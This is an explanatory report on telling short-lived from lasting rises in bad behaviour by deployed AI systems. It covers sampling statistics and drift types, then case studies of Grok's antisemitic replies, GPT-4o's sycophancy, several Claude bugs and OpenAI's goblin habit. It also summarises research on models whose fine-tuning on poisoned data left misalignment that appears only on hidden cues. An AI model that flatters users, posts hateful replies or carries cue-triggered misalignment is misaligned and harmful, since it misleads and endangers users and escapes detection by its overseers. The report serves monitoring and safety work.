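# Telling transient from persistent behavioural drift in deployed AI systems

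## What makes a rise in bad behaviour transient or persistent?

Companies keep monitoring chatbots and other AI systems after release because a system that behaved well in testing may behave worse in use. It may flatter users more often, invent facts, give unsafe advice or produce broken output. Such changes over time are called behavioural drift. Some rises in bad behaviour pass on their own, while others persist or get worse until an engineer fixes the cause. Both can look the same for the first few days, when the operator has to decide whether to wait or take a drastic step such as a rollback (a return to an earlier version of the model, its instructions or the software that serves it).

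Most of the research concerns large language models, programs that answer written prompts with text. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) treats a released model as a series of linked interactions rather than a set of separate answers. After release, the prompts, the users and the documents the system looks up all change, and the company may update the model. Any of these changes can increase bad behaviour.

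### From conversations to a daily count

Operators cannot read every conversation, so they take a sample each day. A judge (usually another language model, sometimes a person) marks each sampled conversation as showing the problem or not. The share marked as showing the problem is that day's behaviour rate. The baseline is the rate over a period that the operator regards as normal.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) applied this procedure to 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model graded the rest from "none" to "severe". The most common severe problem, the assistant confirming a delusion or supplying fabricated information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. OpenAI uses similar methods. The judges described in *Discovering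 unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) score each problem they find from 0 to 7, and OpenAI's *Deployment simulation* covers 20 categories of unwanted behaviour. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* warns that when the relevant conversations are this rare, small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers a great deal.

Suppose an operator grades 2,000 conversations a day, and the judge normally flags 10 of them, a behaviour rate of 0.5%. The underlying rate then rises to 0.8%, or 16 flags on an average day.

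Six extra flags in a day can be due to chance, because each day's sample contains different conversations. In a sample of 2,000 with a normal flag rate of 0.5%, the expected count is 10. If the conversations are independent, the standard deviation of the daily count is $\sqrt{2000 \times 0.005 \times 0.995} \approx 3.2$. Roughly three normal days in four have between 7 and 13 flags, and about one in twenty has 16 or more. After a real rise to 0.8%, about one day in thirteen still has 10 or fewer. Flags tend to cluster when many people ask about the same thing, which makes the count vary more than it would if conversations were independent.

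### The shapes a rise can take

A shock is any event that moves the rate away from its baseline. Whether the rise is transient or persistent depends on what the rate does afterwards. The table gives five simple possibilities for the running example, where *k* is the number of days since the change began. The table shows expected counts, and observed counts will vary around them. In a week with a steady expected count of 16 a day, the observed counts might be 17, 12, 19, 14, 16, 21 and 13.

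| Shape | Expected flags on day *k* | Days 0 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| One-day pulse | 16 if *k* = 0, otherwise 10 | 16, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| Decaying shock | $10 + 6 \times 0.7^k$ | 16, 14.2, 12.9, 12.1, 11.4, 11.0, 10.7, 10.5 |
| Level shift | 16 from day 0 on | 16, 16, 16, 16, 16, 16, 16, 16 |
| Slow ramp | $10 + k$ | 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 17 |
| Recurring episode | 16 on two days in every seven, otherwise 10 | 16, 16, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 16 |

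*Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series* (Chen and Liu, 1993) describes the pulse, the decaying shock and the level shift with a single formula: an event of size $\omega$ adds $\omega\delta^k$ to the series *k* days later. If $\delta = 0$, the effect is gone the next day, and Chen and Liu call the event an additive outlier. If $\delta = 1$, the effect never fades, and the event is a level shift. Anything in between is a temporary change, for which they recommend $\delta = 0.7$ as a working value. The half-life, the time the effect takes to halve, is $\ln 0.5 / \ln \delta$ days, or about 1.9 days at $\delta = 0.7$.

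They also define an innovational outlier, which is a single extra jolt to the random noise that drives the series. The jolt affects later days through the series' dependence from one day to the next. Its effect dies away in a series that keeps returning to a fixed average, but the same jolt leaves a permanent step in some series that wander without one. Whether a shock lasts can therefore depend as much on the system it hits as on the shock itself.

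Someone monitoring a system live cannot tell from the data which of the four types an event is on the day it happens. Chen and Liu show that when an event falls on the last day of the data, its estimated effect is the same under all four types. In the table, every row except the ramp likewise starts at 16 on day 0.

Machine-learning researchers have separately studied concept drift, a change in the data that a model has to deal with. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) distinguishes sudden drift, where one source of data abruptly replaces another, from two kinds of drift that people had been calling "gradual". In gradual drift proper, the old and new sources are both active for a while. In incremental drift, the data pass through a series of intermediate sources that differ only slightly. The fourth standard type is recurrent drift, where an old pattern returns after an interval. *Learner-based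 Concept Drift Detection* (2026) still uses these four types.

The level shift is roughly sudden drift, and the recurring episode is roughly recurrent drift. The ramp could be either of the slower kinds, and the difference matters in practice. Suppose a company releases a new version to a growing share of its users, and the misbehaviour rate is 0.5% for the old version and 0.8% for the new one. The expected count is 13 when half the users have the new version, and it levels off at 16 when everyone has it. This ramp is a level shift spread over the rollout, and the operator could have measured its ceiling from the start by looking only at the new version's users. If the model itself is getting steadily worse, there is no such ceiling to measure.

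Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, call a pulse a blip, meaning that a new pattern takes over for a very short time and then the old one returns, as in an online shop's sales figures on Cyber Monday. *A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining* (2021) uses "outlier" and "blip" interchangeably, but Webb and colleagues define an outlier as one odd example and a blip as a short run of examples that belong together. Which label applies depends largely on the unit being counted. One bizarre conversation is an outlier in their sense. A bad Tuesday with a real rate of 0.8% is a blip, since it involves 2,000 graded conversations, but it is an additive outlier when Chen and Liu's scheme is applied to daily counts.

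### How long is "lasting"?

Webb and colleagues define a blip as lasting no longer than a maximum duration, $\beta$, but they don't give $\beta$ a value because the right one depends on the data stream. (Their printed formula limits the length of the changeover between patterns, but their text makes clear that the blip itself is short-lived.) Leaving $\beta$ open seems right to me only in that someone still has to choose a value before "blip" has a definite meaning.

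A size threshold also can't distinguish a transient shift from a persistent one. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) defines a behavioural shift as a change in a metric of more than a chosen amount from one version of a model to the next. In its example, the threshold is 10 percentage points, and the share of urgent cases in which a medical assistant recommends urgent care drops from 90% to 20%. That threshold would be useless for a behaviour that occurs 0.5% of the time. The definition also doesn't specify how long a shift must last, so a one-day dip and a permanent one both qualify.

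A rise in bad behaviour can be called transient if it returns to baseline within a stated time without a repair, and persistent if it lasts or keeps growing until somebody makes a repair.

Whether a rise counts as transient depends on the stated time. A shock with $\delta = 0.97$ has a half-life of about 23 days. A week after it hits, the running example still shows nearly 5 extra flags a day, so an operator with a one-week horizon would have to call the rise persistent. After 90 days the excess is 0.4 of a flag, so an operator with a three-month horizon would call the same rise transient. It is still far from harmless, because the extra flags add up to $6/(1-\delta) = 200$ over its lifetime, more than a level shift of the same size produces in a month. Because the count is noisy, the operator must also state how close to baseline counts as a return, for instance an underlying rate below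 0.55%, or 11 expected flags.

The words "without a repair" matter because operators intervene. Suppose the rate jumps to 0.8% on Monday, the company rolls back on Thursday, and by Friday the count is at 10 again. The record shows a four-day rise, but it would look much the same if the rollback had done nothing and the rise had been about to end anyway. Whether a change is persistent depends on what would have happened if everyone had left the system alone, and nobody can observe that after a repair. A company that reacts quickly to everything will therefore accumulate a record of short rises, which is not evidence that rises are usually short when left alone.

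Recurring episodes fit the definitions awkwardly. Each bout ends by itself, but the tendency to have bouts does not.

### A lasting tendency can produce a short spike

So far "persistent" has described the daily count. The model behind the count is a separate matter. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses the word disposition for a model's stable tendencies to behave in particular ways, such as refusing dangerous requests. The behaviour rate mixes that disposition with whatever users happen to ask:

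$$\text{behaviour rate} = \sum_j (\text{share of prompts of type } j) \times (\text{rate of bad behaviour on type } j)$$

The shares belong to the users and the rates to the model, and either can move while the other stands still.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe a disposition that can go unnoticed. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on a mixture of ordinary helpful conversations and computer code with hidden security holes. When 20% of the mixture was bad code, the model gave misaligned answers to at most about 2% of a standard set of questions, but this rose to 31.2% when an added instruction told it to format its answers like code. They also trained GPT-4o on recipes, and the fish recipes contained poison. That model responded normally to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the road trip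 became a fishing trip.

In the running example, a model with such a tendency might misbehave on 31% of prompts that contain some cue and on 0.5% of all others, with hardly anyone using the cue. Then a viral post brings the cue into 1% of conversations, and the overall rate becomes $0.99 \times 0.5\% + 0.01 \times 31\% \approx 0.8\%$, or 16 flags. A few days later people lose interest and the count drops to 10. The rise was transient by any reasonable horizon, but the model hasn't changed and would misbehave in the same way if the cue came back.

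A rise can also persist when the model hasn't changed. Suppose the judge flags 2% of conversations about personal matters and 0.3% of all others. If personal conversations grow from 12% to 29% of the traffic, the count rises from 10 to 16 and stays there. Webb and colleagues call this pure covariate drift. They call it pure class drift when only the responses to given inputs change. Telling the two apart takes extra measurements, such as running a fixed set of prompts every day.

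Sharma and colleagues also graded over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They found that potentially disempowering exchanges (ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions) became more common, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Riskier topics had grown as a share of the conversations, but the rates also rose within those topics, so the change in topics cannot fully explain the increase. The timing roughly matched the release of two new Claude models, but the increase was spread over months rather than happening in one step. Sharma and colleagues could not attribute it to any single cause, and since people choose whether to rate a conversation, a change in who gives ratings may account for part of it. Signs that users had actually been harmed rose in the summer and fell again by the end of the period, so that rise looked temporary,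 but the broader measure stayed up.

### Why some shocks last and others fade

A rise in bad behaviour will probably last if someone has to change something to stop it.

The clearest case of a persistent rise is one caused by a change in the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, because they do not change back by themselves. Kaplan points out that providers update models under unchanged names, so a business that builds on one may not know it has changed. Further training can seem to repair a model without fully doing so. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on the insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The models did well on the standard questions but still misbehaved when prompts contained cues related to code. Dubiński and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments were small and artificial, but the results give a reason to distrust a count of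 bad behaviour that returns to baseline after a quick fix.

Training a model on its own outputs can make a rise in bad behaviour grow. If some of this month's flawed answers end up in next month's training data, each round of training carries over a percentage of the excess. The rise is transient if that percentage is below 100 and persistent if it is above 100. At 70%, 6 extra flagged answers become 4.2, then 2.9. At 120%, they become 7.2, then 8.6, then 10.4.

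On a smaller scale, stored context can make drift persist within a session. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested models from ten organisations in long coding sessions and found that they drifted from their usual assistant manner. Compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a shorter version to save space, did not reliably reset them. A single corrective exchange restored the manner without retraining, so persistent drift need not be hard to repair, although the paper's main results rest on one representative session. An operator counting bad behaviour across all users would also see this drift end with each session, unless the system carries saved notes into the next one.

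A rise in bad behaviour that appears with a new default setting lasts as long as that setting remains the default. Kaplan trained a small open model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful. The model gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with step-by-step reasoning switched on and 42% with it off, using the same weights. An operator who turned reasoning off to save money would see the rate of harmful answers jump and stay high, and might well blame the setting, though it had only exposed damage from earlier training.

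Causes that fade tend to come from outside the system. After a news event, for example, many users may ask similar questions of a system whose sources are out of date. Sheahan describes a user who had just felt a strong earthquake and asked where it was centred. The assistant, relying on stale sources, named a different earthquake and held to its answer when the user objected. Many such conversations in one afternoon would produce a spike, which would pass once the sources were updated or people stopped asking. Viral prompts fade as people get bored with them. A temporary overload may lead a system to cut its reasoning short for a few hours. The behaviour recovers when the load falls, provided the normal setting returns automatically. If someone has to restore it manually, the overload causes a level shift that lasts until they do.

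You can't always tell from the cause of a rise in bad behaviour whether it will last. A viral trick for getting round a model's safeguards may vanish in a week, or it may end up on a list that people share for a year.

### False alarms and delay

An operator who monitors a daily count can raise a false alarm, when the underlying rate has not changed, or detect a real change late. If the alarm goes off at every count of 16 or more, chance alone will trigger it on about one normal day in twenty, or some 18 times a year. Requiring stronger evidence reduces false alarms but lengthens the detection delay, which is the time from the start of a real change to the alarm. On a service with a million conversations a day, a rise in bad conversations from 0.5% to 0.8% means 3,000 more of them for each day of delay.

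An alarm about a rise that later fades counts here as a true alarm, because the rate did go up, even if a rollback would have been a waste. Judging whether the rise will last is a separate step that needs data from after the rise began. In the running example, the decaying shock and the level shift have the same expected count on day 0. By day 3 their expected counts differ by about 4 flags, roughly the noise in a single day's count.

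## What did recent episodes look like while they were happening?

Between April 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI dealt with five episodes of bad behaviour in their AI systems that they later explained in public. The shortest lasted 16 hours and the longest more than five months. Engineers wrote the explanations after finding the causes, so they could give each fault a start date. During the episodes, they had complaints, a few test results and several competing theories. Only OpenAI published anything like a rate of the behaviour over time, and only for one episode.

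### Grok, July 2025

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies publicly on the social network X when a user tags it. At about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated code that feeds the chatbot, and the update added discarded instructions to Grok's prompt. The next day Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, sometimes unprovoked, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's statement explaining the update.

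xAI's staff noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July, at most 13 hours after the update. They switched Grok off on X at about 3:13 PM, according to the full text of the statement, which a Dutch-language page reposted under the title *groks instructies*. That makes 16 hours from start to finish, although Engadget puts the shut-off in the evening.

Anyone could see that morning, without a statistical test, that something was wrong, but the cause was much less clear. xAI's first public response, reported a few hours after the shut-off in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), was about deleting posts and blocking hate speech. On 9 July Musk said that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. On 10 July Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, pointed instead to the 4 July weekend, when xAI changed Grok's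 published instructions to tell it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. If that was the cause, the trouble would have begun days earlier.

xAI gave its own answer late on 11 July. Its engineers had run ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions to see which ones mattered, and had traced the behaviour to three lines. One told Grok not to worry about offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. The language model underneath had not changed.

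Because of the tone instruction, Grok answered hateful threads with hateful replies, which then became part of the threads. xAI said it switched Grok off because of "increased abusive usage", so users were causing some of the rise in bad replies by provoking the bot. If xAI had waited, the number of bad replies might well have fallen as people lost interest, but the instructions would still have been in place for the next person who wanted to provoke it.

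Deleting them did not fully solve the problem, because the results of the code, which had run for only 16 hours, were still online. A week after the shut-off, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) quoted a further notice from xAI about its newer model, Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, the model searched the web and found the viral "MechaHitler" meme, and xAI had to adjust the prompt again.

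### GPT-4o, April 2025

In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, then the default model in OpenAI's ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily, which many of them found pleasant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had warnings before the release. A member of the team that tried out each new version by hand told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that the new version "felt off", and staff set up a channel to discuss its sycophancy. But OpenAI released it after it did well in offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, and in an A/B test, which gave it to a small group of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. The test users preferred its answers and were more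 likely to come back the next day.

A larger A/B test probably wouldn't have helped. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it later concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test also measured these ratings, among other things. If users reward flattery, both the training and the test will favour a flattering model. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy itself, so there was no baseline to compare the new version with.

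The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. That Friday, a user on X complained that the model had been acting like a yes-man, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised a fix, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.’ Here’s why* (2025). OpenAI spent the next two days watching usage and feedback. By Sunday it had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new problems.

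On the Friday, a monitor would have had screenshots of absurd praise, which were evidence that the behaviour existed but little evidence of how often it occurred. New weights had also just gone live, which pointed to a lasting change. Two days of watching could have shown how common and how serious the flattery was, but any fading in that time would have come from a change in what users were asking.

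Individual checks were hard to interpret by then. A writer in The Star asked ChatGPT whether they were among the smartest and most impressive people alive, and got a milder answer than the one in a widely shared screenshot. The writer could not tell whether the difference came from ordinary variation between users or from the first patch.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the restored version as having "more balanced behavior", and it was more balanced than the April update. But the restored version dated from late March, and Altman had complained about "the last couple of" updates, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries take to include the March one. They report that OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. An operator comparing against early April would therefore have recorded a full recovery, while one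 comparing against February might have recorded a rise in sycophancy that lasted for months. GPT-5, a less validating default model, arrived in August.

OpenAI has since used changes in users' mood to find conversations worth checking. It found that conversations in which the user's mood worsens are about twice as likely to include a breach of its published rules for model behaviour. This helps to find faults that annoy people, but it would probably help much less with sycophancy, because the user may leave happier than before.

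### Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic's trouble with Claude began on 5 August 2025 and took about a month to fix. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces it to three bugs in the software that runs the models, none of which involved a change to the weights.

The first was a routing error that sent some ordinary Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers Anthropic was preparing for a version that could read much longer inputs. Those requests got worse answers. The error initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from normal variation in user feedback.

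This 0.8% is the share of requests that went to the wrong server, whereas the 0.8% in the running example is the share that a judge flags. In a daily sample of 2,000 Sonnet 4 requests, about 16 would have gone to the wrong server. Anthropic has not published how many of the misrouted requests got visibly worse answers. If a quarter did, the expected count would have risen from 10 flags a day to 14. A normal day has 14 or more about one time in seven, so no single day would have looked unusual. A full week would have produced about 98 flags, more than three standard deviations above the normal 70.

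A monitor that graded live traffic with a good judge and added up its daily counts might have found the routing error by mid-August. Anthropic's evaluations at the time did not detect the problems users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The company later promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

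The bad requests were not spread evenly across users, as the arithmetic assumes they were. Routing was "sticky", so a user who reached the wrong server once was likely to reach it again. Some people had repeated problems that week, while others had none. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

On 25 August Anthropic introduced a second bug, a faulty setting on some of its servers that occasionally gave a high probability to words or characters that made no sense in context. A user writing in English might find Thai script in the middle of an answer. Anthropic introduced a third bug on 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates). This one affected the step that picks out the most probable next words, and sometimes produced completely wrong candidates.

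The third bug's history goes back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that the system sometimes dropped the most probable word and added a workaround. In August 2025 they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem, but removing it exposed a deeper fault. The effects of this fault depended on things like how many requests the system was processing together and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could fail once and work the next time, so anyone who retried a prompt after a bad answer might have concluded that the problem had passed.

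On 29 August Anthropic published a notice saying that Claude Opus 4.1 had given degraded answers from 25 to 28 August and that the company had rolled back the cause. IsDown's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025) preserves a copy. The Opus fault had lasted 56.5 hours (Willison, 2025). A customer reading the notice could reasonably have thought the trouble was over.

But on the same day Anthropic made a routine change to load balancing, the way it spreads requests across servers, which sent many more Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong place. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. If that share had lasted a whole day, the sample of 2,000 would have contained 320 misrouted requests, and on the same assumption as before the judge would have flagged about 90 conversations. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic's engineers did not immediately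 connect them with the load-balancing change because it seemed ordinary.

By then Anthropic had opened an investigation, because the complaints had become more frequent and persisted. On 2 September it rolled back the setting that corrupted the output. On 4 September it deployed a fix for the routing error and rolled back the third bug on Claude Haiku 3.5. On 9 September it told customers in *Model output quality* (2025), a running log on its status page, that it had resolved two issues and was still investigating reports about Opus 4.1. On 12 September it found that the third bug had also affected Opus 3. It could not reproduce that bug on Sonnet 4, but rolled the code back there too as a precaution.

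Total complaints rose a little in early August, rose again around the 25th and jumped on the 29th. Several level shifts caused this pattern. They started on different dates, affected different models and had different fixes, but together they looked like a slow ramp, or perhaps a model getting steadily worse. Fitting a single curve to the total would have given a poor forecast, because the total depended on what Anthropic deployed next.

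### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Six months later, Anthropic had a similar episode with Claude Code. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again describes early complaints that the company could not distinguish from normal variation, and again identifies three causes. This time all three were changes to the product built around the model. Programmers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API saw no effect, so a test run through the API would have missed all three.

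On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium. Long thinking had sometimes made the program appear frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the model was only slightly less capable at medium effort and much faster. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic responded by making the setting easier to find, but most people left it at medium. The company reversed the change on 7 April.

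The second fault began on 26 March. Anthropic had meant to delete old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour, to make resuming it cheaper. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn of that session, so Claude kept working while losing track of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug affected only these idle sessions, and two unrelated internal changes hid it from most of Anthropic's staff. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April.

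Each deletion also prevented the system from reusing stored work, which Anthropic believes is why some users hit their usage limits faster than expected. A monitor could have tracked these failures, which are much easier to count than forgetfulness. A jump in the count starting on 26 March would have given engineers a date and a place to look, though it would not have proved that answers had got worse.

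The third change, made on 16 April, was an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless a task needed more. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and found no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, its engineers ran a broader set of tests with individual lines of the prompt removed, and one test showed a 3% drop for two models. They took the instruction out on 20 April.

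Anthropic's dates show which known faults were active at any time:

| Dates in 2026 | Known faults in Claude Code |
|---|---|
| 4 to 25 March | Lower default effort |
| 26 March to 6 April | Lower default effort and lost reasoning |
| 7 to 9 April | Lost reasoning |
| 10 to 15 April | None |
| 16 to 19 April | Length limits |

On 14 April, when none of the three faults was active, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that developers were complaining that Claude ignored instructions and made more mistakes. One of them, Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft, wrote that the past two weeks had been very frustrating even though he had set the effort to maximum. The lower default cannot explain his experience, but the lost reasoning might, if most of those two weeks came before the fix.

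Complaints lag behind faults because people need time to notice a problem, compare notes and write about it. In mid-April, someone judging by complaints would have concluded that the trouble was continuing. The first two faults had already ended by then, and the conclusion would have been right about the next few days only by coincidence.

The most detailed outside evidence was an analysis posted on GitHub, apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chip company AMD. She found that between late February and early March, Claude went from reading several files before changing anything to editing almost at once. She connected this with a fall in the amount of reasoning. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied in a thread titled *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates* that a February change had hidden the reasoning without reducing it.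 If so, part of her evidence reflected a change in what she could see. But hiding the reasoning would not change how many files Claude reads before an edit, so Cherny's reply addresses only part of the analysis. If the shift did start in late February, the earliest of Anthropic's three changes came too late to explain all of it.

Anthropic published its full account on 23 April. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had first implied that nothing was wrong, then said that it had made some of the changes for users' benefit. Nolan also quotes Dave Kennedy, the head of a security firm, whose team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Anthropic's 3% figure is far lower, but it comes from one test of one instruction, while Kennedy's team tracked defects, security problems and unfinished tasks.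 The two figures don't establish how large the decline was. Nolan also reports that a newer Claude model introduced security flaws in 52% of test tasks, compared with 51% and 50% for older ones. This is weak evidence of a decline in the product during March, because it compares different models.

### The goblins, November 2025 to April 2026

In the longest and least harmful of the five episodes, OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit through several generations of models.

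OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in a check for verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. In the running example, a 175% rise would take the daily count from 10 to between 27 and 28, a much bigger jump than the one to 16. OpenAI detected the change easily but decided that it did not look especially alarming. That was a judgement about harm and had little to do with whether the habit would last.

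The habit grew with GPT-5.4 in early 2026, and this time OpenAI looked at where the goblin mentions came from. The "Nerdy" personality, one of several that ChatGPT offered at the time, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so it mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT. If the cause had been a craze among users, the mentions would have been spread more evenly.

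In training, OpenAI had rewarded the model for answering in a playful, nerdy style. Its engineers compared answers to the same task and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets they examined, this reward was higher for answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin". So the model learned to use the words under the Nerdy prompt. It also began to use them without that prompt, and its rate of use grew by nearly the same proportion in both cases during training.

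The habit could then feed itself, because OpenAI reuses some of a model's outputs as examples for later training. OpenAI searched the training examples for GPT-5.5 and found many that contained "goblin" or "gremlin", and further investigation turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tics. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

OpenAI has not published how much of the excess passed from one generation to the next, so outsiders can't tell whether the loop would have grown or died out without the reward. While the reward was active, it added new goblin mentions to any the model had inherited. OpenAI removed the reward and also filtered creature words out of the training data, which addresses both sources.

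In mid-March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4's rate of mentions fell. Based on the published shares, removing Nerdy should have cut mentions to roughly a third of their former level, assuming its users then got the same kind of answers as everyone else. The rate fell because this removed the group of conversations where the habit was strongest, and the model still had the habit. On a chart of total mentions, though, the fall would look like a shock wearing off.

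GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause of the goblin mentions. It mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy personality. Employees testing it in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, noticed at once. OpenAI added an instruction beginning "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", which Willison (2026) quoted on 28 April. The next day OpenAI published its account, which included a command that lets users remove the instruction.

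Somebody watching in early April would have seen the habit increase for a known reason and then decline. The evidence that it would return was in the training data for a model that OpenAI had not yet released.

### How long each one took

The table treats a rise as judged real from the date the company decided it needed an investigation or a repair. Where the company gives no date for that decision, the table uses the repair date, which is the latest the decision could have been made.

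| Fault | Start | Time until judged real | Time until it ended | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's extremist replies | 7 July 2025 | Under 13 hours | 16 hours | Shut-off, then deletion of the instructions |
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | 24 April 2025 | 3 days | About 5 days | Prompt patch, then rollback |
| Claude, routing error | 5 August 2025 | About 3 weeks | 30 days | Routing fix |
| Claude, corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | Up to 8 days | 2.4 days on Opus 4.1, 8 days on Sonnet 4 | Rollback |
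| Claude, wrong candidate words | 25 or 26 August 2025 | Up to 10 days | About 10 days on Haiku 3.5, 18 on Opus 3 | Rollback |
| Claude Code, lower effort | 4 March 2026 | Up to 34 days | 34 days | Return to the old default |
| Claude Code, lost reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Up to 15 days | 15 days | Bug fix |
| Claude Code, length limits | 16 April 2026 | Up to 4 days | 4 days | Removal of the instruction |
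| Goblins | November 2025 or earlier | About 4 months | Over 5 months, with GPT-5.5 still affected | No full end by 29 April 2026 |

Some of the end dates are too early. Anthropic started deploying its routing fix on 4 September but did not finish on its own platforms until 16 September, 42 days after the error began. It was still deploying the fix on Amazon's service when it published the postmortem.

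The delays have more to do with how visible the behaviour was than with how many conversations it affected. Grok posted its worst replies in public, where a single reply was enough to be noticed. The routing error affected up to 16% of requests in an hour, but each affected user saw only a degraded answer and had no correct one to compare it with.

None of the faults ended without a repair. Several seemed for a while to be ending, such as the goblins after mid-March and the Claude problems after the notice of 29 August. In each case a company had intervened, and the remaining trouble came from something it had not yet found. These cases alone do not show that rises in bad behaviour are nearly always persistent or that waiting is pointless.

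### The rises that nobody explains

The published cases are a poor sample for that conclusion. A company usually writes a long public account of a problem when its engineers have found the cause and the problem either lasted long enough to annoy many customers or was shocking enough to reach the news. A rise that disappears after two days often meets none of these conditions, because the complaints stop and the engineers have nothing left to reproduce.

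Selective publication could make persistent rises look much more common than they are. Suppose a company has 100 real rises in a year, of which 80 fade on their own and 20 persist until someone fixes them. If it publishes accounts of 10 persistent rises and 2 transient ones, readers of those accounts would put the persistent share at 83%, when the true figure is 20%.

On 4 September 2025, the day Anthropic deployed its routing fix, a separate problem began causing errors on Claude Sonnet 4 at 06:25 UTC and was over by 06:50. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.0* (2025) consists of two short notices, neither of which includes a cause. The company wrote that it had "mitigated" the incident, which may mean that someone fixed something or that the errors were stopping anyway. Such errors are different from bad answers, but most short spikes probably leave a similarly brief record,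 if any.

The choice of cases also favours causes inside the company. All five episodes trace back to a change the company itself had made. Such a change has a date, an owner and usually a way to undo it. Spikes with outside causes, which are the most likely to fade, give engineers much less to write up.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary reporting policy, together with six detailed reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Other companies can learn a good deal about causes from these reports. To estimate how often a rise in such behaviour fades by itself, they would also need to know about every alarm in those six months, including the ones that engineers closed without finding anything.

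## Did the model change, or did the traffic, the judge or luck?

When the daily count rises from 10 flags to 16, the model may not have changed. Users may be asking about different things, the judge may have become stricter, or the day's sample may by chance contain more bad conversations than usual. An operator should check these possibilities before asking how long the rise will last. A rollback can't change what users ask about, and if only the judge has changed, a rollback takes a healthy version out of service.

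*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) defines "model drift" as a shift in outputs when the team running the product hasn't seen anyone update the model. This definition covers both a provider's silent update, which changes the model, and a change in what users send, which doesn't. Bajaj lists the two as separate sub-classes.

### Splitting a rise into mix and behaviour

Suppose the model in the running example fails on 2% of health questions and on 0.33% of everything else. Health questions normally make up 10% of the traffic, and then a bad flu season raises their share to 28%.

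| | Health | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations before | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |
| Expected flags before | 4 | 6 | 10 |
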